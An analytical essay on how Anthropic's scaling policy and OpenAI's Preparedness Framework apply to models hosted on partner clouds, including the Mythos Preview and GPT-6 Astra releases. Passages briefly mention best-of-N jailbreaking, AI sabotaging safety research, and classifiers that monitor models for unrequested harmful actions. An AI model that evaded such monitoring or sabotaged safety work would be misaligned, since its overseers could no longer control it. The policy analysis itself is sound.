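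Anthropic could have made a better argument from the exclusion for about ten well-resourced non-state groups. Habryka rejected this argument because a theft by a host would not need new attacks built from unknown software flaws, and because a list that included Amazon and Google would be hard to keep to ten. His first reason is weak because the exclusion depends on what a group is "capable of developing", not on how it carries out a particular theft, and the three hosts plausibly have the money and skill to develop such attacks. Anthropic said it excluded these groups because the model would add little to their ability to do harm, and that reasoning also fits companies that develop advanced AI themselves. The limit of ten is a more serious problem, since several other technology companies might also qualify. Neither Clinton nor Karnofsky relied on this exclusion in public.

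Habryka therefore had the better reading of "insider", but he did not show that Anthropic had broken its policy. The cloud providers may fall under another exclusion, and even if they do not, he could not show that their controls were too weak.

### Whether later versions settled the definition

Habryka suggested, in order of preference, an explicit exception for major cloud providers, a different word for the people Anthropic wanted to exclude, or at least a clear definition of "insider". Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to clarify or revise the point. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would resolve any unintended ambiguity by following the judgement of its chief executive or Responsible Scaling Officer, and would aim to clarify the text in the next update.

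That update was Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect about three months after the dispute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, still does not define "insider", and it contains no list of attackers in or out of scope. The changelog entries since version 3.0 do not mention the subject either.

Anthropic still uses the word "insiders". It recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers guard against "malicious employees and other insiders", and it then refers to controls on "employees and contractors". This suggests that an insider need not be an employee, but Anthropic does not mention cloud providers' staff there.

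Anthropic also says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. This refers to its existing measures, so it does not restore the promise to resist corporate espionage teams. In an appendix, Anthropic says it found lists of required controls for future models "overly rigid" and prefers to describe the argument a developer should make. Karnofsky had similarly written during the dispute that the policy's level of detail was probably a mistake.

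The newer policy comes closest to addressing Habryka's concern in its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow on its own. At the threshold for automated research, it recommends security against the strongest plausible attackers that are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft were all bound by such a regime, Anthropic would not have to treat them as threats to its weights, even if it did not count their staff as insiders.

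## Anthropic's policy since February 2026: "publicly deployed" and the Mythos Preview release

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the requirement to document how its models would meet its standards on a partner's cloud. It has revised the policy four times since without restoring the requirement. In version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic names no cloud platform and defines neither "deployment" nor "publicly deployed". The second phrase now mainly determines what Anthropic must publish about a model sold through Amazon Bedrock.

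A dispute over the phrase "publicly deployed" soon arose. On the day version 3.0 of the policy took effect, Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview, a model far more capable than any the company was selling. Anthropic then gave it to selected outside organisations before publishing an analysis of its risks, and a critic argued that this broke the policy.

### From required standards to Risk Reports

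Under earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Poor safeguards at a host could therefore keep a model off that host's platform.

Anthropic abandoned this approach because the overall danger depends on what every developer does. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI development moves.

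Anthropic has replaced fixed standards with a promise to produce a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must describe the main threats, the models' abilities and Anthropic's safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and decide whether the resulting deployment plans are adequate. Anthropic could therefore now sell a model through a partner's cloud despite weak safeguards there, as long as it concludes that the benefits outweigh the risk and is candid about the risk.

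Each report must cover every "publicly deployed" model. It must also cover an "internally deployed" model if Anthropic decides that the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those in earlier reports. Misalignment here means the AI itself might act harmfully, for example by sabotaging safety research.

Ordinary sale of a model on a partner's cloud almost certainly counts as public deployment. Anthropic does not restrict "publicly deployed" to its own products, and "publicly" more naturally describes who can get a model than who runs the servers. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic described the scope even more broadly, as "all our deployed models".

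A preview for selected customers is harder to classify, because it reaches people outside Anthropic but not the general public. If it does not count as public deployment, a Risk Report has to cover the model only if the rule for internal models requires it. That rule does not mention weapons, so a Risk Report might not have to cover a model whose main danger is help with biological weapons.

### Commitments, plans and recommendations

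Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow on its own. Five passages in version 3.4 of the policy matter most for deployment through cloud partners.

| Wording in version 3.4 | Status | Does it reach a partner's cloud? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Reports cover all publicly deployed models | Commitment | Yes, if the model is on open sale there |
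| The Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, such as "deployment partnerships" | Commitment | Yes, but Anthropic sets no required terms |
| Anthropic will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Company plan, worded as a promise | Probably, through the protections it activated in 2025 |
| Anthropic will keep to the safeguards in its Risk Reports or report noteworthy changes | Commitment to do one or the other | Yes, if the description covers that cloud |
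| Developers should show that "product surfaces" do not make catastrophic misuse significantly more likely | Industry recommendation | Most likely |

A contract to sell Claude through AWS or Google is surely a deployment partnership, so the officer has to review it. But the officer now has less to check it against, because version 3.4 doesn't list criteria that a model must meet on the host's systems. The officer could still object to a contract that let a host run a dangerous model without classifiers, because that would conflict with the promise to maintain ASL-3 protections.

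The status of that promise is unclear. It appears in a column headed "our plan as a company", which, according to a footnote, only summarises commitments from the rest of the policy and related documents. Yet the rest of the policy contains no promise to keep ASL-3 protections at their current strength. One of the related documents, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, is a list of safety goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". But Anthropic also writes that it "will maintain equally or more robust measures over time", which most readers would take as a promise. The fairest reading is that Anthropic may change particular measures but has promised not to weaken the protection as a whole.

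Whether this covers hosts depends on Anthropic's May 2025 announcement. Anthropic's examples of ASL-3 protections include classifiers, access controls for trusted users and security controls, but don't mention partners. However, Anthropic links the term to that announcement, and the protections it activated then included consistent classifiers on partners' platforms and equivalent security controls at the partners. Removing the classifiers from Bedrock would therefore weaken the protections that Anthropic has said it will maintain. This is the best argument that the current policy still requires misuse safeguards on a host's cloud. Even so, the policy doesn't guarantee equal safeguards on every cloud, because Anthropic could argue that better classifiers everywhere make up for weaker monitoring on one platform.

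The recommendations are more demanding. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that neither access through "product surfaces" nor theft of the weights will make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not define "product surfaces", but contrasts them with less restricted internal tools, so the term presumably includes any product that customers use. A developer that sells a model through Bedrock could hardly make this argument without considering how people might use the model there.

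Anthropic says it expects to meet this recommendation continuously but cannot guarantee it. Where relevant, its Risk Reports must discuss whether it believes it is doing so. Anthropic would have to acknowledge any shortfall it recognised in its safeguards on one cloud, but that shortfall would not necessarily break a promise.

For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons, Anthropic's own plan falls further short of what it recommends for developers. It plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, but recommends that developers have security roughly equal to level 4 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. If a host held the weights, its data centres would presumably have to reach that level too, but Anthropic has not promised this.

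### Whether a Risk Report binds Anthropic

If Anthropic states in a Risk Report that the same classifiers run on Bedrock as on its own API, Section 3.2 of the policy requires it either to keep its future practice in line with that description or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in a later Risk Report. Under the policy, Anthropic also "should" try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk.

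Describing a safeguard in a Risk Report therefore doesn't guarantee that it will keep working. If the classifiers on Bedrock stopped working, Anthropic could comply with section 3.2 by disclosing this months later. The rule still makes it harder for the company to drop a safeguard quietly.

Anthropic must document the safeguards for each model a report covers and discuss how well they work, but it does not have to do this for each platform separately. A host without classifiers is a deviation if Anthropic writes that classifiers check all of a model's traffic, but if Anthropic describes only the classifiers on its own API, the description does not cover the host's arrangements.

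In the February 2026 report, Anthropic set out to assess its security controls and deployment safeguards as well as its models. In the August report's chapter on misalignment, Anthropic makes a single claim about "external usage", which is that catastrophic harm is less likely there than in internal use and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". This claim covers both Anthropic's API and Bedrock, and it is too general to commit Anthropic to any particular safeguard at a host.

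Anthropic also disclosed an actual deviation in the August report. As Constantin reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), its biological-weapons classifiers had not run on platforms where contractors worked with its models. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered 133 million exchanges. Anthropic also downgraded its February assessment, which it had made while the filters were still off.

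The case shows how section 3.2 can work in practice, although these platforms were not partners' clouds. Anthropic disclosed the gap publicly about four months after it closed, which the policy allows. The gap opened in the same month that Anthropic activated ASL-3 and said it would keep an inventory of its models across surfaces. Its own contractors' platforms went without these filters for eleven months, so general assurances about platforms that other companies run are not enough.

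Anthropic deserves some credit for the disclosure. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), concluded that the company had voluntarily disclosed a lot of new information, some of it alarming. He also noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an external review of the report but had not used it. The policy requires an external review only if a report both covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and omits information that a safety researcher would need.

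### Promises about partner clouds outside the policy

Anthropic's clearest promises about partners' clouds are in its product terms. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) required prompts and outputs of Anthropic's most capable models to be kept for 30 days "on every platform where these models are offered", starting June 9, 2026. One reason was an attack called best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one will work. Anthropic said the data would stay in the host's environment on Bedrock and Google Cloud.

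Twelve weeks later, Anthropic exempted eligible customers from retention for the Fable models until its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards were ready. Anthropic says it designed them to work the same way whether a customer buys Claude directly or through a cloud partner, with equivalent controls on AWS, Google Cloud and Azure. That is closer to a promise of equal protection than anything in version 3.4. Because the warnings go to the customer, the safeguards should work well against someone who has stolen a customer's password. They would be less effective if the customer's own management were responsible for the misuse, so protection against that depends heavily on how carefully Anthropic decides who is eligible.

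Anthropic can change these terms more easily than its policy. To amend the policy, it needs the board's approval after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and it must publish the new version and record the differences. The policy sets no such procedure for product terms.

The exemption probably did not break the promise to maintain ASL-3 protections either. Anthropic introduced the 30-day rule with Fable 5, more than a year after it activated ASL-3, so the rule was not part of the original protections. But the August Risk Report covered Anthropic's models and safeguards as of July 15, after the rule began and before the exemption. If the report described 30-day retention as a safeguard, Anthropic should report the exemption as a change.

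### The release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, together with Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software. Anthropic named 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, which would use the model for defensive security work. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. In a risk assessment for the model, Anthropic described the release as a "limited-release research preview" for certain customers and said the model was not available for general access.

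In the announcement, Anthropic said that "many" of its partners had already used the model for several weeks. The three cloud companies were probably among them, but the wording does not establish this for each one.

The list of partners also does not show which clouds served the model. Amazon could have used Mythos Preview through Anthropic's API to check its own software, without running the model on Bedrock. If Bedrock did serve it during early access, AWS held a copy of the weights before the public had seen any analysis of the model's risks. By June, Anthropic was telling customers how to use models of this class through Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, but those instructions do not show where Mythos Preview ran in March.

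Version 3.0 was in force for all but the last few days of those weeks, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) had replaced it by the time of the announcement. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised that when it publicly deployed a model "significantly more capable" than those in its latest Risk Report, it would publish a discussion of how the model affected the report's analysis. Anthropic published its discussion on the day of the announcement.

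### Whether early access was public deployment

A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argued that the discussion was weeks late. The reasoning was as follows:

1. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was significantly more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in its latest Risk Report.
2. When it explained its decision, it cited the duty to publish a discussion, so it apparently considered the April 7 release a public deployment.
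3. Only selected organisations received the model that day, so "public" cannot mean available to everyone.
4. The launch partners were also outside organisations, and a harmful model could do enormous damage through them because their products support so much of the internet.
5. Anthropic should therefore have published the discussion when those partners first received access.

The second step relies on a passage the post quotes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. Anthropic restated its duty there as applying whenever "we release" a significantly more capable model, without the word "publicly". In its separate risk assessment, Anthropic also wrote that it had "released" the model to a small set of external customers through a limited research programme, so it described early access as a release. This supports the post's conclusion, although a loose paraphrase in a system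 card does not change the policy itself.

One commenter, who does not work at Anthropic, thought "public deployment" naturally meant that members of the general public could use the model. On that reading, Mythos Preview was not publicly deployed even on April 7, and Anthropic published the discussion voluntarily. The commenter suggested that the system card passage might have come from an earlier card, or from a draft that Anthropic wrote when it still planned a wider release.

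This is a reasonable reading of the words, but it fits Anthropic's conduct less well. It also means the policy doesn't specifically address a model that a few dozen companies are using. Another commenter objected more generally that Anthropic should not make ambiguous commitments and then defend itself with the narrowest interpretation.

Anthropic could also try to distinguish the two releases by saying that a deployment becomes public when the company announces it. That would explain why April 7 counted and the earlier weeks did not. But Anthropic could then postpone its duty to inform the public by keeping a deployment secret, which would defeat the purpose of the rule.

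The post proposed that any deployment outside Anthropic should count as public, which may be too broad. Companies often give unreleased models to outside safety testers, and a duty to publish a risk analysis at that point could discourage this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) asked organisations that test "pre-release" models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices, so the company does not regard every kind of outside access as a release. But an exception for testers would not cover the Glasswing partners, because they were using Mythos Preview to secure their own software.

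These readings would have different consequences for partners' clouds.

| Meaning of "publicly deployed" | Early access to Mythos Preview | April 7 release | Open sale on a partner's cloud | Unannounced preview for selected cloud customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone outside Anthropic uses the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic has announced the deployment | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The general public can get access | No | No | Yes | No |

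The post makes a good case that if the April 7 release was a public deployment, early access was too. It does not prove that Anthropic broke its policy, because under the narrowest reading of "publicly deployed", neither counts. The author thought the matter had little direct effect on catastrophic risk but worried that a company unable to follow its own checklist would struggle with harder decisions.

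The post also addressed whether internal use alone had required an earlier discussion. Under version 3.0, Anthropic had 30 days to publish one after determining that an internal model posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. If it had made that determination on or before March 8, publishing on April 7 was too late. But Anthropic had set no deadline for making the determination, and it described the risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The author was right to consider this part of the case uncertain, because that description doesn't establish that the risk was significantly higher.

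No reply under the post is identified as coming from Anthropic. The company did revise the relevant rules. Its changelog for version 3.3, from May 2026, mentions a refined approach to risk analyses of individual models. In version 3.4, a new model triggers a separate analysis only if it is significantly more capable than all the models whose relevant risks Anthropic has already analysed in public, including in system cards. Anthropic also narrowed the rule for internal models. In version 3.0, as quoted in the post, the rule covered risks from all the policy's capability thresholds, including those for weapons. In version 3.4, it covers only misalignment and automated research. Anthropic still has not defined "publicly deployed", so the same disagreement could arise over its next limited release.

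### Model M under version 3.4

Suppose Anthropic releases model M on its own API on day 0 and on a host-operated cloud on day 14. M crosses the biological-weapons threshold, so Anthropic's plan calls for ASL-3 protections from the start. The API release is a public deployment on any of the readings. Anthropic must publish a separate risk analysis that day only if M is significantly more capable than every model it has analysed. If M is less capable than Mythos 5, for example, Anthropic can include the analysis in the next Risk Report, although it normally publishes a system card with each new model.

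Anthropic's policy does not clearly require a new decision for the release on day 14. The Responsible Scaling Officer must approve "relevant" deployment decisions, but Anthropic does not say whether adding a host is one. If the host already sells Claude under a contract that the officer has reviewed, M might become available there without a further check.

Anthropic should still make sure that classifiers run on the host's cloud, because running without them would weaken its ASL-3 protections. The case for equivalent monitoring is less certain, because Anthropic could say that its protections are as strong overall as before even if the host keeps the logs and reviews them less thoroughly than Anthropic would.

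The security of M's weights depends on the same promise, so Anthropic should not send them to a host without equivalent security controls. But version 3.0 removed the list of attackers, so an outsider can no longer check the host's data centres against a stated level of threat.

The public may wait months to learn any of this from a Risk Report. Suppose Anthropic publishes one on day 40 with a coverage date of day 10. That report must cover M, but only with the safeguards in place on day 10, before the host began selling the model. If the next report comes six months later, around day 220, nearly seven months will have passed since M arrived on the host's cloud. The law may require Anthropic to publish something sooner, but Anthropic deals with its legal duties in separate documents.

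If M launched first on the host's cloud, where any customer could buy it, Anthropic would have the same reporting duties as if M had launched on Anthropic's own API. This could change if the host offered M to 20 selected customers without announcing it. On the narrower readings of "publicly deployed", M would not yet count, and the rule for internal models would not apply if M's only unusual danger was its knowledge of biological weapons. The host could then hold M's weights and serve it to those customers for months before Anthropic had to include M in a Risk Report.

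## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and models sold through Azure and Amazon

Anthropic's reporting duties now depend on whether a model is "publicly deployed". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead refers to "external deployment", which would naturally include an unannounced preview for 20 of a cloud host's customers. But the framework doesn't define the phrase or name any cloud company.

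OpenAI tracks three areas of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical threshold creates an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI promises that High models will have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment, and that Critical models will also have them during development.

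### Whether version 2 is still in force

OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on April 15, 2025. Under the first version (OpenAI, 2023), it could deploy a model only if the model's risk scored "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. OpenAI determined that score by re-running its capability tests on the safeguarded model, an approach it later called flawed. Under version 2, it assesses each safeguard instead. This makes how a model is served more important, because a safeguard that works well on OpenAI's API may be missing from a partner's cloud.

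OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical threshold. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in an upcoming model, Astra. On August 18, it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version. On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3.

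OpenAI does not appear to have published a version 3 of the Preparedness Framework, before that release or since. Its *Path to Astra* links to version 2, from April 2025. In May, when OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties, it called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach. In late September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for the company's newer training practices as still in progress. Version 2 is therefore the best guide to what OpenAI has promised, though a replacement could come soon.

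The missing update matters for hosts because the framework still lists detailed security practices only for High models. In version 2, OpenAI promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard, but it didn't say where it had to specify them. In August 2026, it paused the Astra work that fell short of its new security requirements and described many of those requirements in public, which may satisfy the rule. But nobody outside OpenAI can look up what a company must do to hold a copy of a Critical model like Astra.

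### The clouds that sell OpenAI's models

OpenAI revised its exclusive cloud arrangement with Microsoft in spring 2026 so that other providers could sell its models, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Codex Reach General Availability on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). AWS was offering a limited preview of OpenAI's frontier models by late April and made GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 generally available on June 1.

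Astra reached Amazon much sooner after its release. On September 3, OpenAI gave the model to selected organisations and said in its launch post that the model would reach paying ChatGPT users, the OpenAI API, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock in the following days. AWS opened general access on September 8, according to its *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

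AWS operates OpenAI's models on Bedrock, as it does Claude. Astra runs on AWS's own inference engine, the software that answers requests. AWS says it keeps developers out of the accounts that hold their models on Bedrock, so OpenAI's staff presumably can't enter the systems that run Astra there. Customers of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can sign in with AWS credentials, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026). Their spending on OpenAI's models counts towards their existing commitments to AWS.

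Customers can also set up Codex and ChatGPT Work, another OpenAI product, to use Astra on Bedrock. An employee may therefore be using an OpenAI app while AWS runs the model. Amazon sells agents built with OpenAI's software, with "all model inference on Amazon Bedrock". A promise about OpenAI's "products" could include these services even though OpenAI doesn't operate the model.

Astra's weights are probably at several AWS sites. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists two ways to call the model. One is available only in Oregon, and the other can send requests to different regions within a geographic area or worldwide. AWS can process a request only where it has a copy of the model.

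The arrangement on Azure is less certain. Microsoft itself has traditionally run OpenAI's models there and dealt with the customers. If it does the same for Astra, both clouds are host-operated, and OpenAI depends on Microsoft and Amazon for any safeguard that isn't part of the model.

### Whether a cloud listing counts as a deployment

OpenAI applies the framework to new and changed deployments if they could plausibly reach a capability threshold and no existing Safeguards Report deals with the resulting risks. In these internal reports, OpenAI identifies how severe harm could occur, matches each route to harm with safeguards, and estimates the remaining risk.

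One of OpenAI's examples of a covered deployment is "every frontier model" that it plans to "deploy externally". OpenAI defines neither phrase, but it gives o1 and o3 as examples of frontier models. Astra is more capable than either, so the lack of a definition of "frontier model" makes little difference for the models that AWS and Microsoft most want to sell. It could matter for a smaller model, which OpenAI might not consider a frontier model.

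The meaning of "externally" is clearest from the contrast OpenAI draws with internal use. OpenAI requires misuse safeguards for external deployment, and for large-scale internal deployment of some models it requires safeguards against the AI itself acting harmfully. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, still divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A Bedrock customer is plainly not internal. OpenAI also lists "releasing weights" as a change in a model's deployment conditions, so it doesn't limit deployment to its own servers.

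OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* uses different terms. It distinguishes model developers from "inference providers", which host and run models, and "deployers", which serve models or applications to end users. By these definitions, AWS is an inference provider and a hospital that builds an app on Bedrock is a deployer, so OpenAI could argue that it doesn't deploy Astra on Bedrock.

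That argument is weak. OpenAI wrote the paper to propose rules to governments, not to interpret its own framework, which doesn't separate these roles. OpenAI's launch post also presented Azure and Bedrock as ways it was making Astra available.

The framework's phrase "non-OpenAI deployments" could cause similar confusion. OpenAI considers such deployments of dangerous models when it judges how much risk already exists in the world. The phrase almost certainly refers to other developers' models, because OpenAI goes on to discuss what it would do if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Read alone, however, it could include an OpenAI model that Microsoft runs.

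### Adding a host on day 14

Suppose OpenAI develops a model, M, that crosses the High threshold for biology because it can help people with basic technical training make known biological threats. Before releasing M, OpenAI must run its automated tests, compile a Capabilities Report, and judge that the safeguards in its Safeguards Report are sufficient.

Opening M on a host-operated cloud on day 14 is a new deployment in the ordinary sense, but OpenAI must review it only if the existing reports don't address its risks. The closest of OpenAI's examples is "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model" that makes an existing report "no longer reasonably applicable".

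OpenAI could argue that adding a host isn't a significant change, because M has the same abilities as before and refuses the same requests. OpenAI's examples of significant changes are enabling fine-tuning (extra training by the customer), releasing the weights and adding significant new features. These all let people do something new with a model, which isn't true of selling the same model through another host's similar API. OpenAI also expects most deployments to need few safeguards beyond those it already has.

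But the example also depends on what is in the report. OpenAI has to show how harm could occur "for the given deployment" and which safeguards would prevent it. Suppose that in the day-0 report OpenAI accepts that M's filters will miss some dangerous requests, but relies on its investigators to find and ban the people responsible within a day. On the host's cloud, those investigators may be unable to read the requests or close the accounts. The report would then no longer support its conclusion for the host's customers, and OpenAI should review the deployment. This is the better reading, because a change can remove a safeguard that OpenAI was counting on without altering the model.

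OpenAI can avoid a second review if the day-0 report already covers the host's filters, logs and account controls, because an existing report then addresses the risks on day 14. OpenAI had the chance to do this with Astra, since it announced the Bedrock release five days before AWS opened access. The announcement doesn't show whether the Safeguards Report assessed Bedrock separately.

A review would be harder to avoid if the host's platform offered new features. For example, if a host let customers fine-tune M when OpenAI's API didn't, customers might be able to train away some of M's refusals, and OpenAI gives fine-tuning as an example of a significant change. In the April preview, AWS said customers could reach OpenAI's models through the Bedrock services they already used for "model access, fine-tuning, and orchestration", but that doesn't establish that customers can fine-tune Astra.

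The framework would also apply if M were released on the host's cloud before OpenAI's API. M would still be a frontier model that OpenAI planned to deploy externally, so OpenAI would still have to run the tests.

In ambiguous cases, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides whether the framework covers a model. The SAG is a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, and its chair makes final decisions when needed. This provision refers to ambiguity about "a model" rather than a deployment, but the SAG would presumably also decide whether M's arrival on the host's cloud needs a review.

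If it does, the SAG assesses the safeguards and can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence or propose different conditions. For M, it could recommend that the host keep logs for longer, or that OpenAI wait until the host has installed its filters. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides, and can do so without the SAG. That person also appoints the SAG's members. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

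OpenAI promises to document the reports its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) receives and the SAG's reasoning, and employees can request a summary. It doesn't promise to tell the public when the SAG decides that a new host needs no review, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the SAG had considered the question and decided that the old report still applies, or had never considered it.

### Misuse safeguards on a host's systems

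OpenAI promises that safeguards will sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. It requires a model with High capability to meet the "High standard" in Appendix C of the framework before external deployment, but it calls the safeguards in that appendix illustrative and warns against treating them as a definitive list. OpenAI could therefore drop any one of them when the model runs on a host's cloud and still keep its promise, provided the others were sufficient.

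This flexibility suits a company that sells through several clouds, but makes the promise hard to check. Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) criticised the sections on safeguards for not stating how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The criticism is fair for partner clouds, because OpenAI doesn't say how much evidence it needs about another company's monitoring before counting that monitoring as a safeguard.

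The safeguards in the appendix depend on different things, so some carry over to a host more easily than others.

| Safeguard | What it depends on | What a host-operated cloud needs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals; removal of dangerous knowledge in training | The weights | Nothing more |
| Changes to the model's internal activity as it answers | The software that runs the model | The host must install and run the tool |
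| Automatic blocking of dangerous requests and answers | Live traffic | The host must send traffic through the filters |
| Analysis of usage patterns; human investigation | Stored prompts and answers | The host must investigate or share data |
| Bans on users and organisations | Control of accounts | The host must enforce the ban |
| Identity checks; special access for trusted users | The customer relationship | The host must check customers or pass on their details |

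OpenAI's test results for Astra may only partly apply to Bedrock. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training techniques, so it should carry over to Bedrock if AWS runs the same weights. Astra still failed to refuse about one in twelve of these deliberately difficult requests, which the other layers of protection have to catch. OpenAI's tests of those layers apply to Bedrock only if the same systems run there.

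In a launch post reproduced by HKU SPACE as *Take on your most ambitious work with GPT-6 Astra on Amazon Bedrock*, AWS says that GPT-6 Astra's automated misuse safeguards run inside Bedrock's service boundary and that even AWS operators cannot read prompts while the model is processing them. This is good evidence that some automated protection runs on AWS's systems, but it doesn't show whether that protection is identical to OpenAI's or who can investigate a user after a filter flags their activity.

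Bedrock can also log requests to Amazon S3 or CloudWatch, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing* (2026). Customers keep their own data in these services, so, as with Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the logs do little to catch a customer that is itself misusing the model unless AWS or OpenAI can also read them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a new protection in which the model is trained to refuse a wider range of requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk. Every copy of Astra has this ability, but someone has to tell the model which users to treat more cautiously. OpenAI can identify these users on its own API from its account records. On Bedrock, AWS has the account, so OpenAI would need AWS to assess the customer or to share enough information for OpenAI to do so.

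OpenAI limits Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to testers and members of Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. A cloud provider that offered the version with these abilities would have to know which of its customers OpenAI had approved.

OpenAI's broadest statement about safeguards concerns a different danger, that the model will take harmful actions nobody asked for. OpenAI states in the system card that it has added monitoring for this to "all tool-using inference involved in our external deployment of Astra". Tool use means that the model can take actions, such as running code, as well as write answers. If Bedrock is part of OpenAI's external deployment, as the framework suggests, AWS must be running this monitoring too. If it isn't, either the statement is wrong or OpenAI means something narrower by "our external deployment".

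The monitoring could work on Bedrock without letting OpenAI's staff see any prompts. Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions, and stop activity that may be unauthorised. When a classifier pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action, but on "other surfaces like the API" the task stops. Bedrock's API is most likely one of those other surfaces. A task run in Codex with Astra on Bedrock could be handled either way.

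For M, OpenAI would need to settle these arrangements with the host before day 14 if its Safeguards Report depends on them. It would also have to revisit them if they failed, because it promises to review its safeguards when it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected. A jailbreak that kept working on the host's cloud after OpenAI had blocked it on its own API should lead to a review, but only if OpenAI finds out about it. OpenAI's suggested measures of success include the time it takes to fix a known jailbreak and how quickly monitoring teams detect misuse. To measure either on the host's cloud, OpenAI would need the host's data.

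### Security controls and the host's data centres

OpenAI words its security practices more firmly than its misuse safeguards. Both are in the same illustrative appendix, but OpenAI introduces the security practices with "We will require the following practices for High capability models". The main text also requires every High model to have security controls that meet this standard, so a model like M should have all the listed practices.

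Several of the framework's security measures refer to OpenAI's own staff and systems. Employees must use multi-factor authentication and managed devices. OpenAI will test its "corporate, research, and product systems" by attacking them, and its management will oversee the security programme. An AWS technician who maintains the machines that run Astra is not an OpenAI employee, and Bedrock is not an OpenAI corporate or research system. Bedrock might count as a product system, but that would be a loose reading because AWS owns and runs it.

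Other requirements are not limited to OpenAI's own premises. Access to High models must be "strictly limited" and protected by strong authentication. OpenAI also promises layered protection that includes data centre security, and threat models that map the ways an attacker might reach a frontier model. A threat model that left out the copies held by AWS and Microsoft would miss an obvious way to steal a model. Presumably, then, OpenAI must consider those copies and ensure that access to them is limited, though it doesn't say how the hosts must do this.

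OpenAI also requires "continuous vetting and monitoring of third-party suppliers". This requirement appears under software supply chain integrity, next to rules on hardware and software libraries, so it is mainly about what OpenAI buys to build its own systems. It could reasonably cover a company that rents machines to OpenAI, but it fits AWS less well when AWS runs Astra to sell to its own customers.

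The argument about insiders at Anthropic's hosts would matter less here. OpenAI says its practices protect against "external and internal adversaries" and excludes neither, so a dishonest AWS executive is in scope whether he counts as an insider or an outsider. But OpenAI doesn't say how skilled or well-funded an attacker it expects to stop. Critics could test a host's data centres against a specific promise in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, whereas OpenAI's framework lists good practices, most of which a large cloud company probably follows already.

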